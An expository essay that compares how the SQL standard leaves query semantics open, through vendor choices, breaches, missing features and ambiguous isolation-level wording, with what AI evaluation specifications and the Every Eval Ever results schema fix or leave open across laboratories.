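# Fixed format, open meaning: the SQL standard and the portability of AI evaluations between laboratories

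## What a specification fixes: syntax, semantics and the parts of an AI evaluation

SQL is the language used to query most relational databases, which store data in tables. Researchers at IBM designed it in the 1970s, and other companies built products around it. The American standards body adopted a common definition in 1986, and the international body followed in 1987. One aim of that definition is portability, meaning that a query written for one vendor's product should give the same result on another's. Quite often it does not, even when both products accept the query without an error.

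AI developers now rely on similar shared documents. An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it a set of tasks, marking its answers and reporting a score. The evaluation specification is the documents, data and code that explain how to run the test. Many laboratories may run the same specification on many models and compare the scores, on the assumption that the scores mean the same thing. The history of SQL gives a reason to check that assumption, because database vendors have agreed for some forty years on how to write a query while disagreeing, in places, about what it returns.

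### Syntax and semantics

Take a table called exam, with three rows:

| pupil | mark |
|---|---|
| Ana | 70 |
| Ben | 55 |
| Cara | (null) |

Cara missed the exam, so her mark is null, which is SQL's marker for an absent value. A teacher who wants the class in order of marks writes:

`SELECT pupil, mark FROM exam ORDER BY mark`

Syntax is the set of rules for what a well-formed query looks like. In SQL, for example, FROM must come before ORDER BY, and a query that reverses them is invalid and will normally produce an error message. Semantics is what a well-formed query means, which for a database is the result it must produce. ORDER BY sorts in ascending order by default, but the grammar doesn't determine this. Another language could have exactly the same grammar and sort in descending order by default. The same queries would be legal, but those that didn't specify a direction would return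 their sorted lists in reverse order.

The SQL standard covers both syntax and semantics. In the scope note to the current edition, ISO (2023) describes the series as specifying "the grammar of SQL and the result of processing statements". ISO and IEC publish the series as ISO/IEC 9075, and their joint subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 32, maintains it. A replacement for the 2023 edition is in preparation.

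The split between syntax and semantics is easiest to see in an older edition, ISO/IEC's *Database Language SQL* (1992), usually known as SQL-92. It gives each element of the language a Format and a list of Syntax Rules, which specify what one may write, and a list of General Rules, which specify the effect when the query runs. A vendor's product need not carry out the General Rules step by step, as long as the effect on the data is the same as if it had.

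### Three ways to leave meaning open

Cara's place in the list still depends on the vendor. The General Rules for sorting require a product to put all nulls above every other value or all of them below, but the vendor chooses which. The teacher's query can therefore correctly return either Cara, Ben, Ana or Ben, Ana, Cara.

ISO/IEC call a choice of this kind *implementation-defined*, which means it may differ between products but must be "specified by the implementor for each particular SQL-implementation". It is also implementation-defined whether a product that has to drop trailing digits from a value rounds the value or cuts the digits off. A teacher moving to a new database can at least look these choices up.

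*Implementation-dependent* features may also differ, but the vendor is "not required" to specify how they behave. If the teacher leaves out ORDER BY, the order of the rows is implementation-dependent, and all six possible orders of three pupils are correct. The same is true of ties in a sorted list. If Ana had also scored 55, either she or Ben could come first. The teacher may see one order on Monday but can't rely on getting it again on Tuesday, or after the next software update. SQL-92's annex of implementation-dependent features has more than seventy entries.

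The two terms are easy to confuse, and O'Reilly's *Miscellaneous SQL Topics*, a textbook chapter, singles them out as ones readers need to watch for. But the practical difference is large. A user can plan around a documented choice, but if the choice is undocumented, the only safe course is to write queries whose results don't depend on it.

The remaining kind of openness has no official name, since drafters cannot list what they have overlooked. The text may omit a case, or two careful readers may interpret the same sentence differently. There is evidence of this in the corrigendum, or list of corrections, that ISO/IEC (1999) published seven years after SQL-92. It explained that many of the changes were editorial or clarified the wording, while some corrected "an error or an omission". A vendor who met one of those gaps in 1995, for example, had to guess what the standard required, and a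 competitor could reasonably guess differently. Neither would have found the gap marked in the text.

### Conformance is weaker than portability

The ISO/IEC standard SQL-92 defines conformance for both code and products. Code conforms if it follows the formats and syntax rules, and a product conforms if it processes such code according to the General Rules. A vendor claiming conformance must state which of three levels the product reaches (Entry, Intermediate or Full SQL, each containing the one before). The vendor must also state its choice on every implementation-defined point, but not on implementation-dependent ones. A product can still conform if it has extra features or, more surprisingly, an option that makes it process conforming code in a nonconforming way.

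A conformance test checks whether an implementation gives the outcome the standard requires, so it can check little where the standard leaves the outcome open. On the teacher's query, a test could fail a product for placing Cara between Ben and Ana, but it would have to pass both of the other lists. Two products can therefore hold identical certificates but return different answers, so the query is not portable between them.

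The teacher can fix this by adding the condition `WHERE mark IS NOT NULL`, which removes Cara from the result. Every conforming product must then return Ben followed by Ana. This works because the standard specifies where products may differ.

### From a test item to a score

Researchers who publish a benchmark, a set of test items with a way of scoring them, usually release code with it. Other people who want to run it on other models, with other software, then rewrite or adapt the test. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes a little with each retelling.

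They write as developers of lm-evaluation-harness, one of the best-known evaluation frameworks. An evaluation framework is software that sends test items to a model and scores the answers. Other examples are HELM, from Stanford, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. A framework saves each laboratory from building everything from scratch, but it also brings its own settings. In lm-evaluation-harness, every test comes with a default configuration, which the developers choose with care and users can override.

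In any evaluation software, a score results from a chain of steps: item, prompt, model settings, agent scaffold (in some tests), output, answer extraction, scorer and aggregate score. One question from an imaginary science test can illustrate each step.

The item is "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?", with four options (oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, argon) and a key that marks nitrogen as correct. It is stored in a data file with a fixed layout, and a program can check that each entry has a question, some options and a key. Of all the steps, this is the closest to SQL syntax. Real files still have irregularities. Biderman and colleagues point to a single question in ARC, a benchmark of science questions, that has five options where almost all the others have four. An implementer who has written code for the letters A to D must notice it and decide what to do.

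Next the implementer turns the item into a prompt, the text that the model receives. One common style lists the options under letters and asks for a letter. Another, the cloze style, presents the question without the options, to see whether the model would continue with "nitrogen". The implementer also words the instruction and decides how many worked examples to put before the question, if any, and which ones. Even the spaces and line breaks, which a human reader would hardly notice, are part of the input.

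The implementer has to choose the model's settings as well. Temperature controls how random the choice of each successive piece of text is. The implementer also limits the length of the answer and, for models that reason before they reply, may set how much reasoning to allow. Another choice is whether to ask each question once or to ask it, say, five times and take the most frequent answer.

For a question about the atmosphere, most implementers would stop there and let the model answer directly. Tests of longer tasks, such as repairing a program, need an agent scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text available to it at any moment) and determines when it stops. With a scaffold, the model in the example could search the web for "composition of the atmosphere", and the item would no longer test quite the same thing. Some papers call the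 scaffold a harness, which can cause confusion because the "harness" in lm-evaluation-harness refers to a framework for running tests.

The output can take two quite different forms. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The implementer can let the model write an answer in the ordinary way, or can skip the writing and read off the probabilities. With lettered options that means comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and counting the largest as the model's answer. In the cloze style the framework has to score whole phrases, and it does so by adding up logarithms:

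log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(token *i* | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

No term in the sum can be above zero, so an answer with more tokens tends to get a lower total, which puts "carbon dioxide" at a disadvantage to "argon" regardless of which is correct. An implementer may correct for this by dividing the total by the answer's length, in tokens or characters, or may leave it alone. Biderman and colleagues note that many companies that sell access to their models over the internet do not reveal these probabilities, so an outside tester cannot score answers this way and has to work from written text.

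When the model replies in written text, the evaluation needs answer extraction, the step that finds the answer in the reply. Suppose the model writes, "A good guess would be nitrogen, so B." A rule that takes the first standalone capital letter will extract A, while one that takes the last will extract B. Another implementer may search for the phrase "the answer is", find nothing, and then have to decide whether to mark the reply wrong, ask the model again or leave the item out of the count.

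The scorer is the rule, program or model that turns an output into a mark. In the example it only has to compare a letter with the key. Free text is much harder to score, a difficulty Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. There are many "semantically equivalent but syntactically different ways of expressing the same idea", and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences are equivalent are language models, the same kind of system being tested.

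They describe three kinds of workaround. Test designers can narrow the task until a machine can check it, for instance by using multiple choice or a program that runs the code a model has written. They can pay people to mark the answers, which is slow, expensive and prone to error. Or they can use an automatic grader, now often a judge model, which is a language model that scores the answers. A judge model would probably accept "mostly N₂" for the atmosphere question, while a rule that looks for the word "nitrogen" would not. But a judge model needs its own prompt and settings, so this step repeats much of the chain.

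The last part of an evaluation is the aggregate score. Suppose a test has 90 chemistry items, of which the model gets 81 right, and 10 astronomy items, of which it gets 5 right. Pooling all the items gives the micro average, 86 out of 100, or 86%. Averaging the two subjects' percentages gives the macro average, (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%. Both are reasonable, and a reader who sees only "accuracy" cannot tell which one it is. Biderman and colleagues hold that the micro average is the right one for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test with 57 subjects.

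### What "the same" has to mean

An evaluation specification can leave any of these steps open in the same ways as SQL-92. It may let each laboratory choose the temperature, provided that the laboratory reports its choice. It may allow any make of computer and require no report. Or it may omit a case that nobody considered, such as a reply that contains no letter. Such omissions are a particular hazard for older benchmarks, whose designers had a different kind of model in mind. Biderman and colleagues observe that many of these benchmarks have no authoritative implementation for today's models, and that much of what practitioners know about running them has never been written down.

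When two laboratories follow the same specification, the standard for whether their scores agree has to be somewhat looser than for a database query, because chance affects many models' answers. A laboratory that runs a test twice in the same way may get 86% and then 85%. A reasonable definition of a portable evaluation is one whose score supports the same conclusion when another organisation runs the test. A one-point difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a model has a grasp of school science, but it could matter a good deal to someone choosing between two models that are a point apart.

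The conclusion also depends on the construct, the ability or behaviour that the test's designers want to measure. Hardly anyone would dispute the right answer to the atmosphere question, though one might argue about how much a right answer shows. But two laboratories could run a deception test with the same items, prompt and settings and still disagree about whether a given reply was a lie.

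## How SQL databases came to disagree about the same query

A common explanation for why SQL databases disagree is that the standard "tied down the syntax firmly without so much emphasis on the semantics", as Phil Factor complains in the SQLServerCentral editorial *SQL Standard Confusion*. On this view, the rules are too vague, and clearer ones would end the disagreement.

Ambiguous rules in the SQL standard explain only some of the incompatibilities that users run into. Vendors also differ because the standard explicitly gives them a choice, because they break a clear rule, or because they never built a feature, which may have been optional. Better drafting would help with the ambiguity but do little about the other causes.

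### Choices left to vendors

Take the exam table again and add two pupils, Dan with 62 marks and Eve with 48. Cara's mark is still null. The teacher wants to give prizes to the top three:

`SELECT pupil, mark FROM exam ORDER BY mark DESC OFFSET 0 ROWS FETCH FIRST 3 ROWS ONLY`

DESC puts the highest marks first, and the end of the query keeps three rows. PostgreSQL, a free database, and Microsoft's SQL Server both accept this query, but they give the prizes to different children:

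| Prize | PostgreSQL | SQL Server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cara (null) | Ana (70) |
| 2 | Ana (70) | Dan (62) |
| 3 | Dan (62) | Ben (55) |

Both lists are correct, since vendors may choose where to place nulls. Lane (2005), a PostgreSQL developer, told users on the project's mailing list that nulls "sort high" in PostgreSQL for every data type. SQL Server sorts them low, according to O'Reilly's *How Do You Sort Nulls?*, a section of a SQL handbook. Teradata's database does the same, according to the manual page *Null Sorts as the Lowest Value in a Collation* (2025). Sybase SQL Anywhere lists nulls first in both ascending and descending sorts, according to the handbook. Vertica's *NULL sort order* warns that nulls behave slightly differently in an ordinary ORDER BY and in the sorting inside analytic functions.

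Sybase's arrangement is hard to reconcile with SQL-92, which treats nulls as either higher or lower than all other values, but it fits later editions better. Winand explains in *The implicit null ordering when null ordering is not specified* that since 2003 vendors have been free to let the placement of nulls depend on the direction of the sort. The 2003 edition also added the keywords NULLS FIRST and NULLS LAST, so the teacher can ask for Cara to come last on a product that supports them. A query without these keywords still gets the vendor's default.

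Even specialists get these defaults wrong. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), which presents a test of how well language models write queries for Oracle's database, states that Oracle puts nulls last in an ascending sort and that PostgreSQL puts them first. PostgreSQL also puts them last, as stated in both Lane's message and the tutorial *How to order rows with nulls* from the training company LearnSQL.

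Division is similar. In the standard, an exact decimal number has a scale, the number of digits after the decimal point, and an integer has a scale of zero. Addition keeps the larger of the two scales, and multiplication adds them. For division, the scale is implementation-defined. Lane quoted these rules, from the 1999 edition, to a user who had blamed the standard for the way PostgreSQL divides integers. PostgreSQL's developers had chosen a scale of zero, so 55 / 2 gives 27, while MySQL gives 27.5. If the teacher asks for every pupil `WHERE mark / 2 > 27`, MySQL's list includes Ben, whose mark is 55, but PostgreSQL's doesn't.

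*How “Standard” is the SQL Standard?*, by the University of Edinburgh database researchers Guagliardo and Libkin, lists MySQL's decimal result among features that do not behave as expected. Many users would agree, since they want an integer, but the result breaks no rule in the wording that Lane quotes.

The freedom is a nuisance for vendors too. The engineers behind HyPer, a newer database, wrote on their blog Database Architects (2015) that they could not tell from the division rule what the correct behaviour should be. They usually copied PostgreSQL to avoid fragmenting the language further, but even that was awkward here because PostgreSQL works out the scale while the query runs and HyPer's designers wanted to fix it beforehand. ISO/IEC also leave averages partly to the vendor. They require only that the average of a column of integers have a scale of at least zero, so the mean of 70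 and 55 may come back as 62.5 or as a whole number.

### Breaches of clear rules

Oracle's database treats a string with no characters in it as null. In SQL-92 these are plainly different things: a string's length may be zero, and null is distinct from every non-null value. The difference matters because SQL has three truth values. Comparing anything with null gives "unknown", and WHERE keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. Guagliardo and Libkin give this example:

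`SELECT * FROM R WHERE 'a' <> ''`

The letter a differs from an empty string, so the condition is true and the query should return every row of table R. Oracle returns nothing, however many rows R has. For the same reason, a teacher who searched in Oracle for pupils with a written comment, using `WHERE comment <> ''`, would get an empty list.

MySQL also breaks the standard on division by zero. In *NULL/0*, an exchange between Garamond and Lane on the PostgreSQL mailing list, Lane quotes the 1999 rule that the database must raise an exception, or stop with an error, if the divisor is zero. MySQL returns null instead. SQL's averaging function skips nulls, so a school that computed marks per pupil for each class and then averaged over the classes could omit an empty class without noticing. MySQL has a strict mode that restores the error, but Guagliardo and Libkin found that it applies only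 to statements that change data, so queries still return null.

They are also scathing about how MySQL handles types. MySQL stores TRUE as the integer 1 and automatically converts text to numbers, so it accepts the condition `WHERE TRUE + 4 - '5'`, evaluates it to zero, treats zero as false and returns no rows. SQLite, a small database that programmers often embed in other software, lets a column for numbers accept text that isn't a number. Ocelot's *SQLite and Standard SQL*, a feature-by-feature check, fails it on the first item for this reason.

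Clearer drafting of the standard probably could not have prevented these disagreements. Oracle's handling of empty strings, for example, was not the result of an unclear definition.

### The asterisk in nested queries

`SELECT *` means "return all the columns", and few parts of SQL look simpler. Guagliardo and Libkin show how it can go wrong with a table R that has a single column, A. They begin with a query that lists the column twice:

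`SELECT R.A, R.A FROM R`

Oracle, SQL Server, IBM's DB2, MySQL and PostgreSQL all run this and give the same answer. The result has two columns, both with the name A. Next they wrap the query in another one, which ought to hand back the same result:

`SELECT * FROM (SELECT R.A, R.A FROM R) R1`

Now only PostgreSQL runs it. Finally they put the wrapped query inside EXISTS, which checks whether a query returns any rows at all:

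`SELECT * FROM R WHERE EXISTS (SELECT * FROM (SELECT R.A, R.A FROM R) R1)`

Oracle, SQL Server and DB2, which have just rejected the wrapped query, accept it as part of this larger one. MySQL still refuses.

| System | Original query | Wrapped query | Inside EXISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | runs | error | runs |
| SQL Server | runs | error | runs |
| DB2 | runs | error | runs |
| MySQL | runs | error | error |
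| PostgreSQL | runs | runs | runs |

Guagliardo and Libkin trace this behavior to a clear rule in the standard rather than to vague wording. In most places the asterisk is shorthand for a list of column names. The wrapped query therefore becomes a request for column A of R1 twice, and because R1 has two columns with that name, the reference is ambiguous. Directly under EXISTS, the standard replaces the asterisk with an arbitrary constant. This is sensible because EXISTS ignores the contents of the rows, and it avoids the ambiguity because no column names are left. Oracle, SQL Server and DB2 follow the standard in both places.

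Under the standard, the same piece of SQL can be valid in one position and invalid in another. Computer scientists prefer a language to be compositional, meaning that a part keeps its meaning wherever it appears. MySQL achieves this by always expanding the asterisk into names. PostgreSQL does so by returning all the columns without looking them up by name, which Guagliardo and Libkin consider the most reasonable design. They regard both as justified departures from the standard.

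PostgreSQL may hardly be departing from the standard when it runs the wrapped query. The query is invalid SQL, and ISO/IEC class the treatment of invalid SQL as implementation-dependent, which seems to leave a vendor free to run it. MySQL's behavior is harder to justify, because it rejects the EXISTS query, which is valid.

The asterisk in `SELECT *` was once much less well defined. C. J. Date's *A Critique of the SQL Database Language* (1983) asks when it becomes tied to a specific set of columns. If someone later adds a column to a table, does an old program that uses `SELECT *` start to return it? The SQL definition of the time left this "implementation-defined", and Date thought it unfortunate to leave the decision to vendors.

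### Missing and optional features

Many portability problems are more mundane, such as a product lacking an operator or having it under another name. Mishra and colleagues point out that models trained on other dialects often end a query with `LIMIT 3`, which Oracle rejects. Oracle has supported the standard form, `FETCH FIRST`, only since version 12c. The standard operator for set difference (the rows in one result but not in another) is `EXCEPT`, while Oracle traditionally uses `MINUS`. Guagliardo and Libkin consider these the simplest discrepancies, typically well documented and fairly easy to deal with.

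Larger features are harder to translate. Phil Factor notes that the standards committee was late to decide that SQL needed procedural extensions, such as loops and branches. By then several vendors had their own, and customers had written a great deal of code in them. Petkovic (2008), in *SQL Standard and Its Implementations*, cites Oracle's table hierarchies as a case where a vendor departed from the standard in both syntax and semantics. Even competitors don't always diverge, though. Petkovic also reports that vendors cooperated on SQL/OLAP, a set of features for analysing data, and implemented the specification in exactly the same way.

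### Isolation levels, where the text is ambiguous

The best evidence for the common explanation comes from the rules for transactions. A transaction is a group of actions that belong together, such as taking 40 from one bank account and adding it to another. It ends with a commit, which makes its changes permanent, or a rollback, which cancels them. A busy database runs many transactions at once and interleaves their steps. The execution is serializable if it has the same effect as running the transactions one at a time, in some order.

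Guaranteeing that can slow a database down, so SQL-92 has four isolation levels, which let a programmer accept some risk in return for speed. It describes them with three phenomena. READ UNCOMMITTED permits all three, READ COMMITTED forbids dirty reads, REPEATABLE READ also forbids non-repeatable reads, and SERIALIZABLE forbids phantoms as well. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, showed that one can read the English description of each phenomenon in two ways. In the strict reading, the phenomenon occurs only once something has actually gone wrong. In the broad reading, it occurs as soon as something might. With two transactions, T1 and T2:

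| Phenomenon | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty read | T1 writes a value, T2 reads it, then T1 rolls back and T2 commits | T1 writes a value and T2 reads it before T1 has ended |
| Non-repeatable read | T1 reads a value, T2 changes it and commits, and T1 reads it again | T1 reads a value and T2 changes it before T1 has ended |
| Phantom | T1 searches for rows, T2 adds a matching row and commits, and T1 repeats the search | T1 searches for rows and T2 writes a matching row before T1 has ended |

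They also write the readings in a shorthand, where w1[x] means that T1 writes item x, r2[x] that T2 reads it, c a commit and a an abort (a rollback). The two versions of a dirty read are then:

- strict: w1[x] … r2[x] … (a1 and c2, in either order)
- broad: w1[x] … r2[x] … ((c1 or a1) and (c2 or a2), in any order)

The broad version covers all four combinations of endings, and the strict version only one.

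Suppose that accounts x and y hold 50 each and T1 moves 40 from x to y. T1 sets x to 10. Before T1 updates y, T2 adds up the two balances, finds 60 and commits. T1 then sets y to 90 and commits. The accounts held 100 before and after the transfer, so T2 could not have found 60 if the transactions had run one at a time. On the strict reading, none of the three phenomena occurred, because T1 never rolled back, neither transaction read anything twice, and no rows were added. The broad reading counts T2's read of x as a dirty read. Berenson and colleagues construct a similar failure for each of the other two phenomena and conclude that the standard's drafters must have meant the broad reading.

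That conclusion conflicts with the drafters' aim. They had described phenomena rather than a mechanism so that vendors could use methods other than locking, which makes one transaction wait until another has finished with the data. Berenson and colleagues show that their own repaired, broad definitions amount to locking. Some other methods avoid the bad result in the transfer example without making either transaction wait. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction sees the committed data as it stood when the transaction began, so T2 would see 50 and 50 and its total would be right. *Generalized Isolation Level Definitions* (2000) was a later attempt to find unambiguous rules that do not favour a mechanism.

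Snapshot isolation has a flaw of its own, though. The database refuses a commit only if another transaction has changed the same item and committed since the first one began. Suppose a couple hold accounts x and y jointly, with 60 in each, and the bank lets either balance go negative as long as the sum does not. Both partners try to withdraw 100 at the same moment:

1. T1 reads both balances, finds 120 in total and approves a withdrawal from x, since 20 would remain.
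2. T2 reads its own snapshot, also finds 120 and approves a withdrawal from y.
3. T1 sets x to −40 and commits.
4. T2 sets y to −40 and commits, because no other transaction has written to y.

The couple now have −80. If the transactions had run one after the other, in either order, the second would not have gone through, because only 20 would have been left. Berenson and colleagues call this write skew.

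No transaction here read uncommitted data, and none would have seen a changed value or a new row if it had repeated a read. On the strict reading, snapshot isolation therefore avoids all three phenomena, so a vendor going by the table of levels could sell it as SERIALIZABLE, and some apparently did. The evidence about particular products is weaker than the evidence about the mechanism, but *Isolation levels*, an unsigned article reposted on a programming site, names Oracle and PostgreSQL as not having guaranteed a serial order at that level. PostgreSQL's developers changed its SERIALIZABLE level in 2011.

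But ambiguity only partly explains even this case. Berenson and colleagues found a separate clause in SQL-92 that requires the SERIALIZABLE level to provide what is "commonly known as fully serializable execution". Write skew plainly violates that requirement. The PostgreSQL manual, which W3Cschool's *Transaction Isolation* reproduces, also states that a paragraph defines the top level and that the phenomena define only the other three. Berenson and colleagues argue that readers mistook the table for the whole definition because it is so much more prominent than the clause. A vendor who read the whole standard carefully should not have made that mistake.

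The lower levels have no such clause, and their definitions were incomplete as well as ambiguous. Forbidding all three phenomena does not stop T2 from overwriting a value that T1 has written but not committed. If T1 is setting both x and y to 1 while T2 is setting both to 2, the database can end up with x at 2 and y at 1, which neither transaction would produce on its own.

### Errors and silent changes

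An incompatibility does much less harm if it produces an error message. A developer who moves a query to Oracle and gets an error at the word LIMIT will know about the problem within seconds. But if the developer moves the prize query from SQL Server to PostgreSQL, it returns the wrong three names without any error.

| Incompatibility | Main cause | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Place of nulls in a sorted list | choice left to vendors | different rows |
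| Integer division | choice left to vendors | different numbers or rows |
| Empty string in Oracle | breach of a clear rule | missing rows, sometimes an error |
| Division by zero in MySQL | breach of a clear rule | a null where an error should be |
| Text in SQLite's number columns | breach of a clear rule | bad data that the database accepts |
| Asterisk inside EXISTS in MySQL | breach of a clear rule | an error |
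| LIMIT in Oracle | missing feature | an error |
| Write skew at SERIALIZABLE | ambiguous text, despite a clear clause | a wrong balance, occasionally |

A query usually fails when the database lacks a feature it needs, whereas differences in the choices left to vendors usually change its result. This is awkward because the standard permits those differences. The asterisk puzzle is strange but fairly harmless, because every system that runs the queries gives the same answer.

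The same cause can also produce either an error or a silent change in results. Guagliardo and Libkin describe a long Oracle transaction that builds a piece of text, gets an empty string and tries to store it in a column that doesn't accept nulls. Oracle aborts the whole transaction, which is disruptive but gets noticed. In a WHERE condition, the same empty string would have removed some rows without raising an error.

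Silent differences can go unnoticed through a good deal of testing. The prize query gives the same result everywhere until a pupil misses the exam. Mishra and colleagues point out that two queries may return identical rows from one set of test data and different rows from another, and that differences over nulls don't show up if the test data has none. Write skew is even harder to catch because it occurs only when two transactions overlap in a particular way, so a bank might see it once a year and be unable to reproduce it.

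### Why the differences lasted

SQL products came before the SQL standard. Gorman (2001), secretary of the American committee since its first meeting in 1978, recounts the early history in *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?*. In 1982 the committee took on standardising a relational language and started from a redrafted IBM specification. Over the next two years members expanded it into a much more ambitious one. But by 1984 companies everywhere were building databases that closely resembled IBM's DB2, and the committee cut much of the specification so that as many of these databases as possible could comply. The result became the 1986 standard.

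Because the rules were written after the software, IBM's definition of the language partly described how existing products worked rather than how a well-designed language should work, as Date observed in 1983. In places it gave definite answers that IBM's own software contradicted. On some questions about cursors, which keep a program's place in a list of results, he got the answer "not defined".

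A programmer who moved between products could also request the same isolation level by name and get a different guarantee. IBM had used "repeatable read" for full serializability, and several products followed. SQL-92 then gave the name to a weaker level that still allows phantoms, which are new rows that appear when a transaction repeats a query. Berenson and colleagues complain that reads at this level are not repeatable, despite its name.

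Once customers depend on a behaviour, a vendor has a strong reason to keep it. Lane conceded that PostgreSQL's integer division surprises novices, but he expected it to stay because of "twenty-plus years of backwards compatibility". He was equally firm about the default position of nulls. Changing either behaviour would break working programs, which is a reason to keep both even in a free database like PostgreSQL, and it doesn't require any wish to trap customers.

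Vendors could also conform to the standard without implementing much of it. SQL-92 had three levels, and the lowest, Entry, was essentially the full version of the 1989 standard. Gorman reports that virtually all vendors applied for testing at that level only, so nobody could be sure how well their products implemented the newer material. The US government, whose agencies could buy only databases that had passed, ended its testing programme in 1996, after which vendors lost little by ignoring the harder parts of the standard.

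Gorman attributes what followed to lock-in. A customer whose programs rely on one vendor's special features can't easily leave, so that vendor can charge more and worry less about competitors. In 1996 he had predicted that without official tests there would be fewer vendors, higher prices and more proprietary features. Five years later he found fewer vendors on the committee, though he admitted he couldn't say the end of testing had caused this. He could not find enough price records to check the second prediction. His evidence for the third was a survey in which most vendors were adding the kinds of features in the 1999 standard, but the vast majority did not intend to follow its specification.

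That supports the idea that vendors put their own versions first. It doesn't prove that they did so to lock customers in, and Gorman, who had worked on the committee for more than two decades, was not a neutral observer. Lock-in also explains new proprietary features better than it explains old quirks. Oracle is unlikely to have won customers by treating an empty string as null. Inertia seems enough to explain that quirk and most of the small differences in what ordinary queries mean.

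### How much ambiguity explains

Ambiguous wording explains few of these incompatibilities. It contributes to only one of the eight in the table, write skew, and another clause in the standard resolves that ambiguity. The claim that SQL has precise syntax and loose semantics is therefore about half right. The semantics are loose in places, but often because the committee chose to leave them open and said so in the standard. In other places the semantics are clear, and a vendor does something different. The syntax is also less uniform than the claim suggests, since products often reject standard forms or have their own.

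Eight examples are a small sample, and critics of SQL naturally pick the striking ones. Guagliardo and Libkin call their collection the tip of the iceberg, name eight areas they did not cover, including grouping, transactions and updates, and say there are many more. They also suspect that a standard written in ordinary prose misleads the people who implement it. This is plausible, but they don't trace any of their examples to a misread sentence. Ambiguity may also be under-counted because it comes to light only when two vendors resolve it differently and somebody notices.

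Ambiguous wording in the standard can also be harder to deal with than its share of the disagreements suggests. A user can look up where a product sorts nulls, and can report MySQL's division by zero as a breach of the rule. But a vendor who sells snapshot isolation as SERIALIZABLE can defend the label by citing the standard's table of isolation levels, and the customer may never learn that the standard can be read another way.

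## What current AI evaluation specifications fix and what they leave open

AI evaluation has no single text like SQL-92 that specifies both what people may write and what results it must produce. A laboratory running someone else's test has to work from a mixture of file formats, program code and official guidance. These may fix an element of the test, such as the temperature, leave the choice to the laboratory but provide a place to record it, or not address it at all.

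### A common format for results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format for evaluation results and a public repository of results that use it. Researchers had been publishing results in papers, leaderboards, blog posts and log files whose formats didn't match. The new format is a schema, a formal list of the fields a data file must or may contain. Each record describes one run of an evaluation.

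Suppose that a university runs the imaginary 100-item science test on a model, which gets 86 items right. The record would have five blocks:

| Block | Contents | Entry for the science test |
|---|---|---|
| Source metadata | who ran the test, and whether the result comes from a run or from a paper or leaderboard | the university, an independent party, from its own run |
| Model information | the model's name and how the tester reached it | the name, and the company whose servers ran the model |
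| Generation configuration | settings for producing answers | temperature 0, at most 500 tokens |
| Evaluation results | scores and how to read them | 0.86, higher is better, range 0 to 1 |
| Instance-level data (optional) | prompt, output and mark for each item | 100 lines, one of them about the atmosphere |

The evaluation results block comes closest to defining what a score means. For every score, the contributor must state whether lower is better, and can also give the score's type (binary, continuous or a set of levels) and its minimum and maximum. This prevents some mistakes because, as Batzner and colleagues point out, 0.31 is a good result on a toxicity measure but a poor one on a coding test.

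The direction, type and range of a score don't determine what earned it, though. One university might accept "mostly N₂" for the atmosphere question and another might mark it wrong, yet their metric fields would be identical. Tests of harmful behaviour leave even more open. A record can show that a model's harm rate was 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better, without defining a harmful act. Contributors can put a definition in the description field and can also record the name and prompt of a judge model, but neither is required.

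A validator program checks each record before it enters the repository. It looks for missing required fields, text where there should be a number, values outside a permitted list and inconsistent objects. It also checks that any companion file exists and warns about probable duplicates. In SQL's terms, these are syntax checks. A record would pass even if the contributor ran the test at a temperature of 1 and wrote 0 by mistake. Some required fields are also easy to satisfy. Every record must name the evaluation framework, for example, but a contributor who doesn't know it can write "unknown".

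By 4 May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources with 31 different reporting formats. Batzner and colleagues calculated the share of each format's records that filled a given field, then averaged those shares across the formats. The model's name was always present, an identifier for the metric was present 77% of the time, the inference platform (the service that ran the model) 27%, and temperature 23%.

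These are macro averages, so a format with a hundred results counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. The gaps are larger when each result counts equally, with the platform missing or "unknown" for 98% of results. About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for academic papers, and many of those papers presumably predate the schema. The fill rates are therefore better evidence of how researchers reported results in the past than of how well people follow the schema.

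### Why the format accepts incomplete records

Batzner and colleagues accept partial records mainly for coverage. Judging by the fill rates, a standard that required every setting would probably exclude most existing results. They also prefer leaving an unknown setting blank to filling in a default without saying so. If nobody knows the temperature, for example, the record omits it, and later users can exclude such records from their analysis.

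Fields were chosen on the same principle. A field had to appear already in at least one framework or published result. Most contributors also had to consider it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score and expect that other people could supply it. Similarly, the American SQL committee cut its draft in the 1980s so that existing databases could comply. Both groups started from what was already in use and accepted a smaller specification in return for wider coverage.

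The project also does not choose between conflicting results. One of its examples is LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, which scored 63.7 on MMLU under HELM and 48.8 under lm-evaluation-harness. The repository keeps both records, each with the name of its framework, and readers decide whether they are comparable. Batzner and colleagues write, "We do not arbitrate which of two methodologically valid evaluation runs is 'correct.'" SQL-92 would be of little use if it did the same, because its General Rules are meant to settle which results are correct. But keeping both records does make disagreements easier to find, and the team has used the repository to study inconsistent versions of one metric and differences between published HELM results and its own reruns.

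However, the repository can't be entirely neutral about scoring, because converting logs to its format sometimes involves deciding whether an answer is correct. To save contributors work, the team wrote converters that turn the logs of HELM, Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness into records. When an lm-evaluation-harness log has no score for an item, the converter enters zero and marks the answer incorrect. When a HELM or Inspect log has no score, the converter compares the model's output with the reference answer. A correct answer of "nitrogen" could therefore be marked incorrect if it came from an lm-evaluation-harness log and correct if it came from the other two. This affects only the item-by-item file, not the headline score.

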